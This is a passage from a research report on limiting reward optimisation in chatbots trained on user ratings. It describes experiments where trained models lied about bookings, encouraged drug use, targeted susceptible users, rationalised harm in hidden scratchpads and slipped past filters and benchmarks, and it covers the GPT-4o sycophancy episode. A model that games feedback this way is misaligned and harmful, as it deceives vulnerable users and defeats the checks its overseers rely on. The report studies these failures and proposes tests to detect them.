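| Therapy talk | Approval for a habit such as gambling, theft or violence | Encourage the habit, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking assistance | A ticket or a table, although the booking tool always failed | Claim that the booking had gone through, or talk the user out of it |
| Action advice | Help deciding whether to try something harmful | Leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
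| Political questions | Agreement | Endorse even extreme views |

The starting model gave harmful replies only in some of the action-advice conversations. After a few rounds of training, it gave them in every setting, and they became more extreme with further training. In one conversation, a chef who had given up heroin after an overdose asked whether a small hit would help him through a food critic's visit, and the trained chatbot called it a great idea. In another, it told a transplant patient that skipping one dose of the drug that protects the new organ probably wouldn't make much difference. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became harmful.

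The researchers acknowledge that they rigged parts of the simulation. In the therapy conversations, they explicitly told the rating model that the user wanted approval. The results therefore show what training does with ratings that reward bad advice, but not how often real people give such ratings.

### Singling out susceptible users

Williams and colleagues then let only some simulated users reward harmful replies. Each conversation began with notes about the user, like those a chatbot with memory keeps. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful replies, the policy learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users while treating the others well.

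Their example is Mateo, a restaurant owner who shouts at his staff and snaps at his wife. The chatbot receives the same message from him with two different sets of notes about him. When the notes describe him as open to feedback about his anger, the chatbot helps him look for its causes. When they describe him as convinced that the chatbot is infallible, it advises him to yell more often.

The policy learned to target susceptible users faster when the groups' notes differed only in whether they liked red or blue than when the notes mentioned gullibility. In the two hardest versions, half the users were susceptible, and the opening messages differed subtly or not at all. The policy gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% with the others.

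Averages hide this pattern. In the run where 2% of users were susceptible, those users' average rating rose from 4.3 to 6.5, and the other users' rose from 6.8 to 7.1. Weighted by group size, the overall rating rose by about 0.39 points, of which the susceptible users contributed 0.04. The rest came from users whom the chatbot treated well, so a team that watched only the overall rating would think the run had succeeded.

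### What filters and benchmarks missed

The researchers mixed standard safety data into the training, which did little even when it made up 75% of the total. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data, which helped in some settings but backfired in booking assistance. There the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead discouraged users from booking, for example by suggesting to a film lover that subtitles might be tiring.

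In therapy talk, the filter recognized most of the harmful conversations, and the share it removed eventually approached 100%, yet the chatbot still learned to encourage harmful habits. The team's forum post of the same name, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, attributes this to the conversations that passed the filter. Among those, slightly worse advice still earned higher ratings than good advice, and the policy extrapolated from that difference. Clipping a score has a similar weakness because it preserves differences between scores within the clipping limits.

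Public benchmarks were no better at finding the problem. One of them measures sycophancy, the tendency to agree with and flatter users, by checking how far a model's accuracy shifts when the user suggests an answer. Lower scores are better:

| Model | Sycophancy score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 |
| Therapy talk, all users susceptible | 0.21 |
| Therapy talk, 2% of users susceptible | 0.13 |
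| Therapy talk, all users susceptible, with safety data | 0.06 |

The model trained with safety data looked less than half as sycophantic as the starting model, but it still encouraged harmful habits in therapy conversations. Reading the chatbot's reasoning would not have been a reliable check either, because when the researchers let trained models reason in a hidden scratchpad, the models usually rationalized the harmful advice as good for the user.

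### Whether a tighter limit would have helped

KTO, like DPO, has a setting $\beta$ that keeps the policy near a reference model. Most of Williams's runs used $\beta = 0.1$, so they can't be used to compare weak and strong penalties. The printed algorithm doesn't specify whether the reference model stays fixed or is updated each round. If it is updated, the penalty doesn't count how far the policy moved in earlier rounds, as happened when Ackermann's team reset the reference model.

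A cap on the average KL per conversation would probably have missed the targeting. Raising the probability of a harmful reply from 1% to 99% takes 4.5 nats, but if this happens for only 2% of users, the average is 0.09 nats.

Stopping earlier would have made the harm less extreme, but Williams and colleagues would have had only a few rounds to stop before harmful replies appeared. They trained until the rating leveled off, then evaluated the version with the highest rating, since a developer would choose that version in practice. Here, that version came from late in training, when the behavior was already extreme.

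Follow-up outcomes would have helped only if the team had looked at susceptible users separately. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and harmful advice leaves each of them one standard deviation worse off without affecting anyone else. The average across all users then falls by 0.02 standard deviations, which would take about 39,000 answers per version to detect. Among susceptible users alone, fewer than 20 answers per version would be enough.

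Each round of Williams's training resembles a quantilizer with $q = 1/16$, which can make a harmful reply at most 16 times as common. But each round starts from the policy the last one produced, so the caps multiply to 256 after two rounds and 4,096 after three. A reply that starts at 0.1% could reach 1.6%, then 26%, and by the third round the cap is above 100% and no longer limits it. A quantilizer that selected once from the original model's replies would have kept it at 1.6% or below. The comparison is rough, because KTO doesn't copy the top sixteenth exactly and the researchers ranked different users' conversations against each other.

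### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its models on a mixture of reward signals. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

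The silent sister example shows how this could happen without setting off a KL alarm. Suppose the main reward scores the questioning reply 1 point higher than the flattering one, while thumbs-up ratings favor the flattering reply by 2 points. The reference model gives each reply half the time, and $\beta$ is 0.91. Training on the main reward alone lowers flattery to 25%, with a KL divergence of 0.13 nats from the reference model. Training on the average of the two signals raises flattery to 63%, but the divergence is only 0.04 nats. Judged by KL divergence, the second model would look more cautious. OpenAI's account doesn't mention a KL penalty or a stopping rule, so outsiders can't tell whether a stricter limit would have changed the outcome.

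OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small share of users who received it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy evaluation that could have confirmed this. It released the update based on the users' reactions and later called that the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a weak check because it relied on thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had just added to the reward, and on side-by-side preferences and usage.

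OpenAI said it would treat personality and behavior problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to evaluate models for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight and, in some cases, run an opt-in trial phase. In its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had also promised to change its training techniques.

### What laboratories have disclosed about emotional reliance

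OpenAI had studied emotional reliance before the update. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a thread on its developer forum, links to its research on emotional use of ChatGPT and to a randomized trial run with the MIT Media Lab. But OpenAI acknowledged in May 2025 that it had not yet made this work part of the checks a model must pass before release.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study of real use from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. The researchers used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to rate 1.5 million Claude conversations for whether they could distort users' beliefs, replace their value judgments or lead them to act against their own values. Distorted beliefs were the most common of these problems, with severe cases in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but severe cases were much more common in conversations about relationships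 and lifestyle.

Some of the cases resemble the flattering reply about the sister. Claude called people it knew only from the user's account "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users what to do about the relationship. Other users sent messages Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

Among rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got more thumbs-ups than the baseline. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies, and it sometimes preferred the more harmful option. They measured the potential for harm in single transcripts, not users' later wellbeing, and people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't. Still, a team that trains on either signal can't assume that the reward will discourage such replies.

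### Whether anyone has tested a limit on users' wellbeing

In their experiments on KL penalties, stopping points and selection, Gao, Ackermann, Laidlaw, Karwowski, Khalaf and their colleagues used a reward model, an AI judge, a program or a simulation as the truth. None of the experiments measured how users fared. Published tests that vary one of these limits on a chatbot and then measure its users' wellbeing are hard to find, and there may be none.

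The British trial by Kirk and colleagues comes closest to such a test. They varied the strength of relationship-seeking in five steps from −1 to +1, with the unmodified model at 0, but did not limit training. Users found the +0.5 version the most engaging, and the appeal dropped at +1. The +0.5 version also produced the most attachment and the strongest wish for future AI companionship.

A team that stopped increasing the dose when users' ratings peaked would therefore have chosen the version people became most attached to, with no discernible gain in wellbeing. Current practice isn't far from that peak. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 is at about +0.28 on their scale.

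The trial also found that 23% of participants came to like the chatbot less over the month but felt sadder when conversations ended. Relationship-seeking versions produced about one more such case for every 23 users than relationship-avoiding versions did, and one more for every 11 when the conversations were also about emotional topics. These estimates come from one-sided tests on a classification of individual trends, so they are less certain than the trial's main results. A team could use the same design to test the limits directly by assigning people to policies trained under different limits and following them for four weeks.

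### Five checks before release

Until someone runs such a test, each team has to look for gaming in its own model. The following checks should use conversations like those in training, because the general benchmarks failed to detect the problem in Williams's experiments.

1. Plot the wellbeing reward against a held-out outcome for every limit tried, such as each penalty weight, saved version or quantile. The outcome should be something that training never used, which rules out thumbs-up ratings if they are part of the reward. The sign of failure is a reward that keeps rising from one limit to the next while the outcome levels off or falls. The team should also plot users who were lonely or in distress at the start separately, since a small group barely moves the average.

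2. Read the replies whose probability has risen most. The team samples replies from the limited policy, sorts them by the log ratio of new to old probability, and mixes the top few hundred with ordinary replies so that reviewers can't tell which is which. Failure looks like a stock phrase that would suit any user or a reply that reviewers wouldn't want a friend to receive. In Williams's filtered runs, the chatbot told a truck driver struggling to quit smoking that it wasn't there to judge or lecture him. It offered someone tempted to sell counterfeit goods much the same assurance. Either reply might pass on its own, but the repetition gives it away.

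To find omissions, the team runs the same check in reverse. It samples from the reference model and reads the replies that have become much rarer under the limited model. The team should worry if these include most of the warnings, questions and disagreements.

3. Examine the conversations with the highest KL divergence separately. A team can rank conversations by their distance from the reference model and look at the top 1% or 2%. The check fails if distressed or trusting users are heavily over-represented there, or if reviewers rate the replies below the reference model's. This can reveal a targeted group even when nobody knows what sets it apart, as with the users who liked red.

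It is also useful to send the same message with different notes about the user, as Williams and colleagues did with Mateo. If the limited model's advice changes more than the reference model's does, it may still be gaming the reward. In the comments on the forum post, a reader suggested running evaluations with each user's stored notes. The reply was that this would be cheap enough to do periodically and would probably catch some of the harmful behavior but not all of it. The KL ranking can also miss flattery that was already common in the reference model.

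4. Test over many turns. Williams's conversations lasted one or two turns. Exploratory training on up to ten turns was too unstable to produce more harm, which says little about what a better training method would do. Real conversations can run much longer. Sharma and colleagues describe users who asked Claude what to say to a romantic interest across 50 to 100 or more exchanges and sent its answers almost word for word.

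A team can have simulated users with varied profiles, played by a different language model than in training, talk to the chatbot for 20, 50 and 100 turns. It then counts reassurances, ready-made messages and requests for permission at each length. If the counts climb much faster with conversation length than the reference model's do, the chatbot is probably still gaming the reward. With real users over several weeks, the team should look for Kirk's pattern, in which people enjoy the chatbot less but miss it more.

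5. Run all of these tests on the reference model too, meaning the original one and not merely the last release. Failure here is a higher reward with no better outcome, or a worse outcome for any group of users, even if the average has improved.

The team can do part of this comparison before training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* shows that best-of-n sampling makes an undesirable behavior more common when that behavior is over-represented among the highest-scoring replies, and that light training under a KL penalty has a similar effect. Suppose 20% of the reference model's replies are flattering, but 40% of its top-scoring tenth are. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ samples from that tenth, so it will flatter users 40% of the time. The team can measure this by labeling a few hundred replies before any user talks to the new version.

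## Weighing the wellbeing gains that limits give up

Any limit that keeps a policy near its reference model blocks some improvements along with the gaming. This loss is easy to miss, because an undertrained chatbot can pass every test for gaming and users rarely complain about advice that could have been slightly better. A team therefore has to estimate the loss separately and compare it with the harm of training too far.

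### What a misplaced limit costs

The curves that Gao and colleagues fitted give a first estimate. Suppose a reinforcement learning run stops at $t$ times the peak distance $d^*$, where distance is the square root of the KL divergence. Since $\alpha = \beta(1 + \ln d^*)$, dividing the gain at that point by the peak gain cancels the constants:

$$\frac{R_{\mathrm{RL}}(t\,d^*)}{R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d^*)} = t\,(1 - \ln t).$$

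The same step for best-of-n sampling gives $t(2 - t)$.

| Distance, as a multiple of the peak distance | KL divergence, as a multiple of the peak's | Share of peak gain, reinforcement learning | Share of peak gain, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 60% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 85% | 75% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 89% | 75% |
| 2 | 4 | 61% | 0% |
| 2.7 | 7.4 | 0% | −195% |

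Few teams could push best-of-n past the peak, where it looks more dangerous than reinforcement learning. If the peak is at the best of 150 replies, the best of six is about half as far from the original model, and it keeps 75% of the gain while using a twenty-fifth of the computing. Going twice as far as the peak would take about 24 million replies to every message. Overshooting badly is mainly a risk in reinforcement learning, where a run can simply continue.

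Stopping short of the peak seems better, going by the table, since in reinforcement learning stopping at half the peak distance loses 15% of the gain and going to twice that distance loses 39%. Errors in locating the peak also tend to be multiplicative, because $d^*$ depends exponentially on the fitted constants. Suppose a team thinks the peak is equally likely to be at half or at twice its estimate, and equally high in both cases. Stopping at the estimate keeps 73% of the peak gain on average, and stopping at two thirds of it keeps 82%.

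However, the formula also makes a more distant peak higher. The peak gain is $\beta d^*$, so for a given $\beta$ a peak twice as far away is twice as high. Averaging the formula over all the constants the team considers possible gives a curve of the same form, with the average $\alpha$ and $\beta$. In the example, where $\beta$ is known, the best stopping point for the average gain is exactly the estimate. A team that cares only about the average gain therefore has little reason to hold back because of this uncertainty. It has more reason to hold back if it considers a loss worse than a missed gain of the same size, or if the average leaves out some of the harm.

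These percentages measure a gold reward model's scores, not effects on people's lives. The reinforcement learning formula probably overstates the gains from very light training because its slope is infinite at the start. If a reward gives harmful replies higher scores from the beginning, the best distance from the starting model is zero and a limit gives up nothing. But if the score is mostly right, a cautious limit can give up large gains. Karwowski's stopping rule, for example, lost 10% to 44% of the true reward in simulations.

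### How much wellbeing is at stake

The percentages mean little without the size of the peak gain, which no one has measured for a wellbeing reward. Trials of chatbots with real users give some idea of what gains are possible.

The advice trial by Luettgau and colleagues suggests that people often follow ordinary personal advice but benefit little from it. The trial tested eight versions of the adviser, varying the prompt (safety-oriented or minimal), the advice (concrete or general) and whether the adviser had access to the user's personal details. At the follow-up, 75.6% of the people who had received personal advice reported following it, compared with 59.5% of the control group, who had chatted about hobbies. More than 60% reported following even advice that an AI grader classed as high-stakes. The two groups' combined wellbeing scores differed by −0.02 at the follow-up, with a 95% interval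 from −0.07 to 0.04.

A mistake in such a chatbot would reach many people's lives, while a tighter limit would probably sacrifice little. But the study covered only one conversation per participant, and the researchers filtered out harmful replies beforehand. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received at least one. The participants also reported their own behavior. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) let people discuss a real donation with a chatbot, another person or nobody. Participants rated the chatbot more trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but donations did not differ between the groups.

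Giving the model personal details did raise wellbeing in Luettgau's trial, by 0.05 at the follow-up (interval 0.01 to 0.08) compared with versions that lacked them. This uses no KL budget, because the reference model can receive the same details, but the team must watch for the targeting that Williams and colleagues found.

In the British trial by Kirk and colleagues, emotional health differed by close to zero between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions of the chatbot, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. Social health differed by 0.04, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.10. Going by the upper ends of these intervals, a developer who refused to make the chatbot more relationship-seeking would have given up at most about 0.05 standard deviations of emotional health and 0.10 of social health.

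The relationship-seeking versions also had drawbacks. On 100-point scales, participants felt 6 points sadder when conversations ended and were 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. At the end of the month, 44% of participants spent extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot. The trial's doses have no direct equivalent in nats, so the results support a strict limit on this trait but don't show what its value should be.

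Participants randomly assigned to talk about emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to UK policy debates, by 0.06 standard deviations. They were no worse off than people in a separate study who had only one conversation, whereas the policy group was better off. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations took the place of something more useful, although they did not randomly assign people between the two studies.

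Therapy chatbots have had much larger effects. Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to a chatbot called Therabot or to a waiting list. After four weeks, scores on the PHQ-9, a standard 27-point depression questionnaire, had fallen by 6.13 points with Therabot and 2.63 on the waiting list. The difference of 3.5 points is about 0.58 standard deviations of the change in scores, ten times the largest difference in Kirk's trial.

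There are several reasons to expect a smaller effect in ordinary use. Participants knew which group they were in, and a waiting list doesn't control for the attention and activity the chatbot provides. The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, a commentary on the trial, adds that about 27% of participants were already receiving other treatment. Staff also checked every message after Therabot sent it. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies.

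Therabot's developers made it useful by fine-tuning a language model on therapy dialogues that experts had selected. In this report's terms, they built a better reference model, so a KL limit measured from that model wouldn't have removed any of the benefit. The trial doesn't show what further training on a wellbeing reward would have added.

A newer trial suggests that even specialized design may add little. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared a therapy app, plain ChatGPT and no intervention over three weeks in 147 adults who were not in psychiatric treatment. Compared with no intervention, the app reduced depression scores on the PHQ-9 by 0.47 standard deviations and ChatGPT reduced them by 0.44. The app and ChatGPT did not differ significantly on any measure, and neither significantly improved general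 wellbeing. But with 44 people using the app and 60 using ChatGPT, the researchers could reliably have detected only a difference of at least about half a standard deviation, so the app could still be moderately better.

*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots*, a meta-analysis, reports an average benefit of 0.40 standard deviations across ten studies of depression and almost none across eight studies of anxiety.

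Not using a chatbot can help too. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) recruited people who would accept $40 a week to give up AI, and randomly assigned 625 of them to give it up or carry on. Those who gave it up were less lonely and socialized more. This doesn't contradict Kuta's result, because nine conversations about one's problems are very different from habitual use, and depression is a different outcome from loneliness. But the deactivation result suggests that the reference model may already be doing some harm, which a limit on distance from that model does nothing to reduce.

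If the peak gain from reward training is about 0.05 standard deviations, stopping at half the distance that produces it gives up less than 0.01. If the peak gain is as large as Therabot's effect, stopping there gives up about 0.09, which is more than any difference in emotional or social health in Kirk's trial. The evidence so far favors the smaller peak gain for general chatbots. For clinical use, teams can apparently get much of the larger gain by improving the reference model first.

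### A better reward instead of a tighter limit

A limit only controls how far a flawed reward can change the chatbot. A team could instead improve the reward, which would move the peak in actual wellbeing. Gao and colleagues estimate how much this might help if a team periodically collects new labels on the current policy's replies and trains a new reward model.

Suppose the team divides the distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds. Each round covers $d/k$ and gains $(d/k)(\alpha - \beta \ln(d/k))$, so the rounds together gain

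$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d + \beta \ln k).$$

At the distance where the gain from a single round peaks, $k$ rounds gain $1 + \ln k$ times as much, or 2.4 times for four rounds. With four rounds, a team could stop at half that distance and still gain 1.5 times the single-round peak.

The formula assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same from round to round, although each new reward model scores a policy that has already changed. It also assumes that distances add up, so four rounds of distance 1 give a total distance of 4. It applies the fitted curve to short distances, where the curve is least reliable. Its predicted gain grows without limit as rounds are added, and Gao and colleagues, who did not test the formula, expect it to break down at some point. In the simulations in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, the benefit of extra rounds began to level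 off after three.

Still, the formula compares well with collecting more labels in one go. Under the $\sqrt{\min(\ln M, K)}$ law, a thousand times as many comparisons multiplies the attainable gain by only about 1.4. The difference arises because Aouad and colleagues assume that the team chooses which replies to compare before learning anything about their quality. In repeated rounds, the team compares the replies that the last round favored, including those that gamed the reward. Aouad and colleagues list this kind of adaptive collection as future work.

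For a wellbeing reward, the value of repeated rounds depends on where the labels come from. If users who like flattery rate the new responses, each round reinforces the previous round's mistake. If the labels are follow-up outcomes, four rounds of three-week follow-ups add at least twelve weeks, and each outcome comparison provides very little information. Extra rounds also don't reduce the effect of random label noise, which Gao and colleagues connect with $\alpha$. The best compromise is probably to have trained reviewers label the responses, looking for the specific failures of the last round.

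Training several reward models on the same labels is cheaper. In the ensemble experiments described earlier, taking the lowest of five scores allowed a much weaker KL penalty without overoptimization. Aouad and colleagues, surveying the literature, write that ensembles and other pessimistic scoring methods can mitigate the problem. They also cite a paper by Eisenstein and colleagues, who write in its title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". According to the survey, Zhu and colleagues proved that a policy trained on the most likely reward estimate can fail where one trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds, provided the comparisons cover the relevant replies.

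Pessimism, or taking the lowest score from several reward models, also gives up some gains. Reward models disagree most about replies that were rare in their training data, so pessimism discourages good unusual replies as well as bad ones, much as the χ² penalty does.

A wellbeing reward usually adds up several scores, and a team can limit each one separately. Moskovitz and colleagues proposed a constrained approach to such mixtures in 2023. In general, a constrained method gives each component a ceiling and adjusts its weight during training:

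$$\max_\pi\ \sum_i (w_i - \lambda_i)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_i] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Here $w_i$ is the normal weight of component $r_i$, and $\lambda_i \ge 0$ rises while the component's average exceeds its ceiling and falls back otherwise.

Suppose the flattering reply about the sister earns 5 points for warmth and 3 for everything else, while the questioning reply earns 3 and 3. If the reference model gives each reply half the time, average warmth is 4. With a ceiling of 4 on average warmth and a normal weight of 1, $\lambda$ for warmth rises to 1 and cancels that weight, so the model keeps giving each reply half the time. The other components can still improve the policy. Zhang and Ive's system parroted users because similarity to their messages earned points. A ceiling at the level of real therapists' replies would have removed the reward for any similarity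 beyond that level.

The drawback is that the team has to find a ceiling for every component, which means finding several peaks instead of one. Warmth and empathy scores also overlap, so a policy can exceed the useful amount of warmth while each score stays under its own ceiling. Because the ceilings apply to averages, the team would still have to clip the score of each reply.

### Withheld help and misplaced trust

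Supporters of looser limits can point out that many of the users who would benefit have no other source of help. Kuta and colleagues cite estimates that only 23% of people with depression in high-income countries, and 8% in poorer ones, receive minimally adequate treatment. A developer who sets a cautious limit is making a decision about these users' health, just as one who sets a loose limit is. The loss from a cautious limit is also easy to overlook, because someone who would have recovered faster with a better chatbot never finds out.

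Advocates of tighter limits argue from users' trust in the system. Participants in Kirk's trial rated their comfort with sharing personal information at 68 out of 100, far above their other signs of attachment, and most people in Luettgau's trial said they had acted on the advice they were given. A chatbot that games its reward exploits this trust, and its users can't see that its advice has changed. Users can look elsewhere if the advice is bland, but they may see no reason to when it is harmful and given in a warm tone.

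The first argument is strongest when the alternative to the chatbot is no help at all. But under a tight limit, users still get the reference model, so they lose only the difference between that model and a more heavily optimized one. The trials above suggest that this difference is often small and that developers can improve the reference model by other means.

The second argument is weaker if the harm is mild and reversible. A developer can loosen a limit later, but nobody can undo a relapse or a missed dose of medication. For a user who struggles with procrastination, a limit that is too tight or too loose does no lasting damage. The case for a tight limit is therefore much stronger in conversations about health crises, addiction or leaving a partner than in routine ones.

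Both sides also have to agree on what counts as harm. In the trial behind *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), people who reflected on their careers with a GPT-4o agent became less committed to their plans than people who did the same exercises in a plain journal. For some of them, reconsidering may have been sensible. A team should decide whether such changes count as harm before it looks at the results, or it will be tempted to count every change as a gain.

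### A choice between two limits

Suppose a team has to choose between limits of 1 nat and 4 nats per conversation, and training uses the whole limit. The numbers here are illustrative. The team thinks the peak is equally likely to be at 1, 4 or 16 nats and equally high in each case. The table gives the share of the peak gain that each limit keeps:

| Location of the peak | Limit of 1 nat | Limit of 4 nats |
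|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 100% | 61% |
| 4 nats | 85% | 100% |
| 16 nats | 60% | 85% |
| Average | 81% | 82% |

The averages are practically the same. If the peak gain is 0.06 standard deviations, the looser limit is better by about 0.0003.

Suppose that 2% of users are fragile, and that a certain kind of reply leaves them one standard deviation worse off. The reference model gives them this reply 0.1% of the time. If training finds that the reply scores well, a limit of 1 nat lets its frequency rise to 22%, and a limit of 4 nats lets it rise to 67%. The extra harm from the looser limit is 45% of one standard deviation for 2% of users, or 0.009 standard deviations per user on average. The looser limit is worthwhile only if the chance that training finds the reply is below about 4%. Few teams could claim a chance that low after the experiments by Williams and colleagues, in which trained models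 learned to single out a susceptible 2% of users.

The answer changes if the team knows the peak is at 4 nats. The tighter limit then gives up 15% of the gain, which is also about 0.009 standard deviations. With the looser limit, the average gain and harm would cancel out even if training were certain to find the harmful reply. But the gain would be too small for any user to notice, while the fragile users would be nearly half a standard deviation worse off, so a team that prioritizes them would still choose 1 nat.

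If the peak gain were 0.5 standard deviations, as a therapy chatbot might achieve, the looser limit would add about 0.075 standard deviations, more than eight times the extra harm.

The size of the gain also determines whether the team can find out which case it is in. Detecting a difference of 0.009 standard deviations between the two limits would take about 185,000 follow-up answers per version. A team that expects a gain this small should choose 1 nat, since it could not confirm that 4 nats was better. Detecting a difference of about 0.077 takes only about 2,700 answers per version. A team that expects a gain this large should start at 1 nat, run the comparison, and move to 4 nats only if users do better overall and fragile users do no worse.
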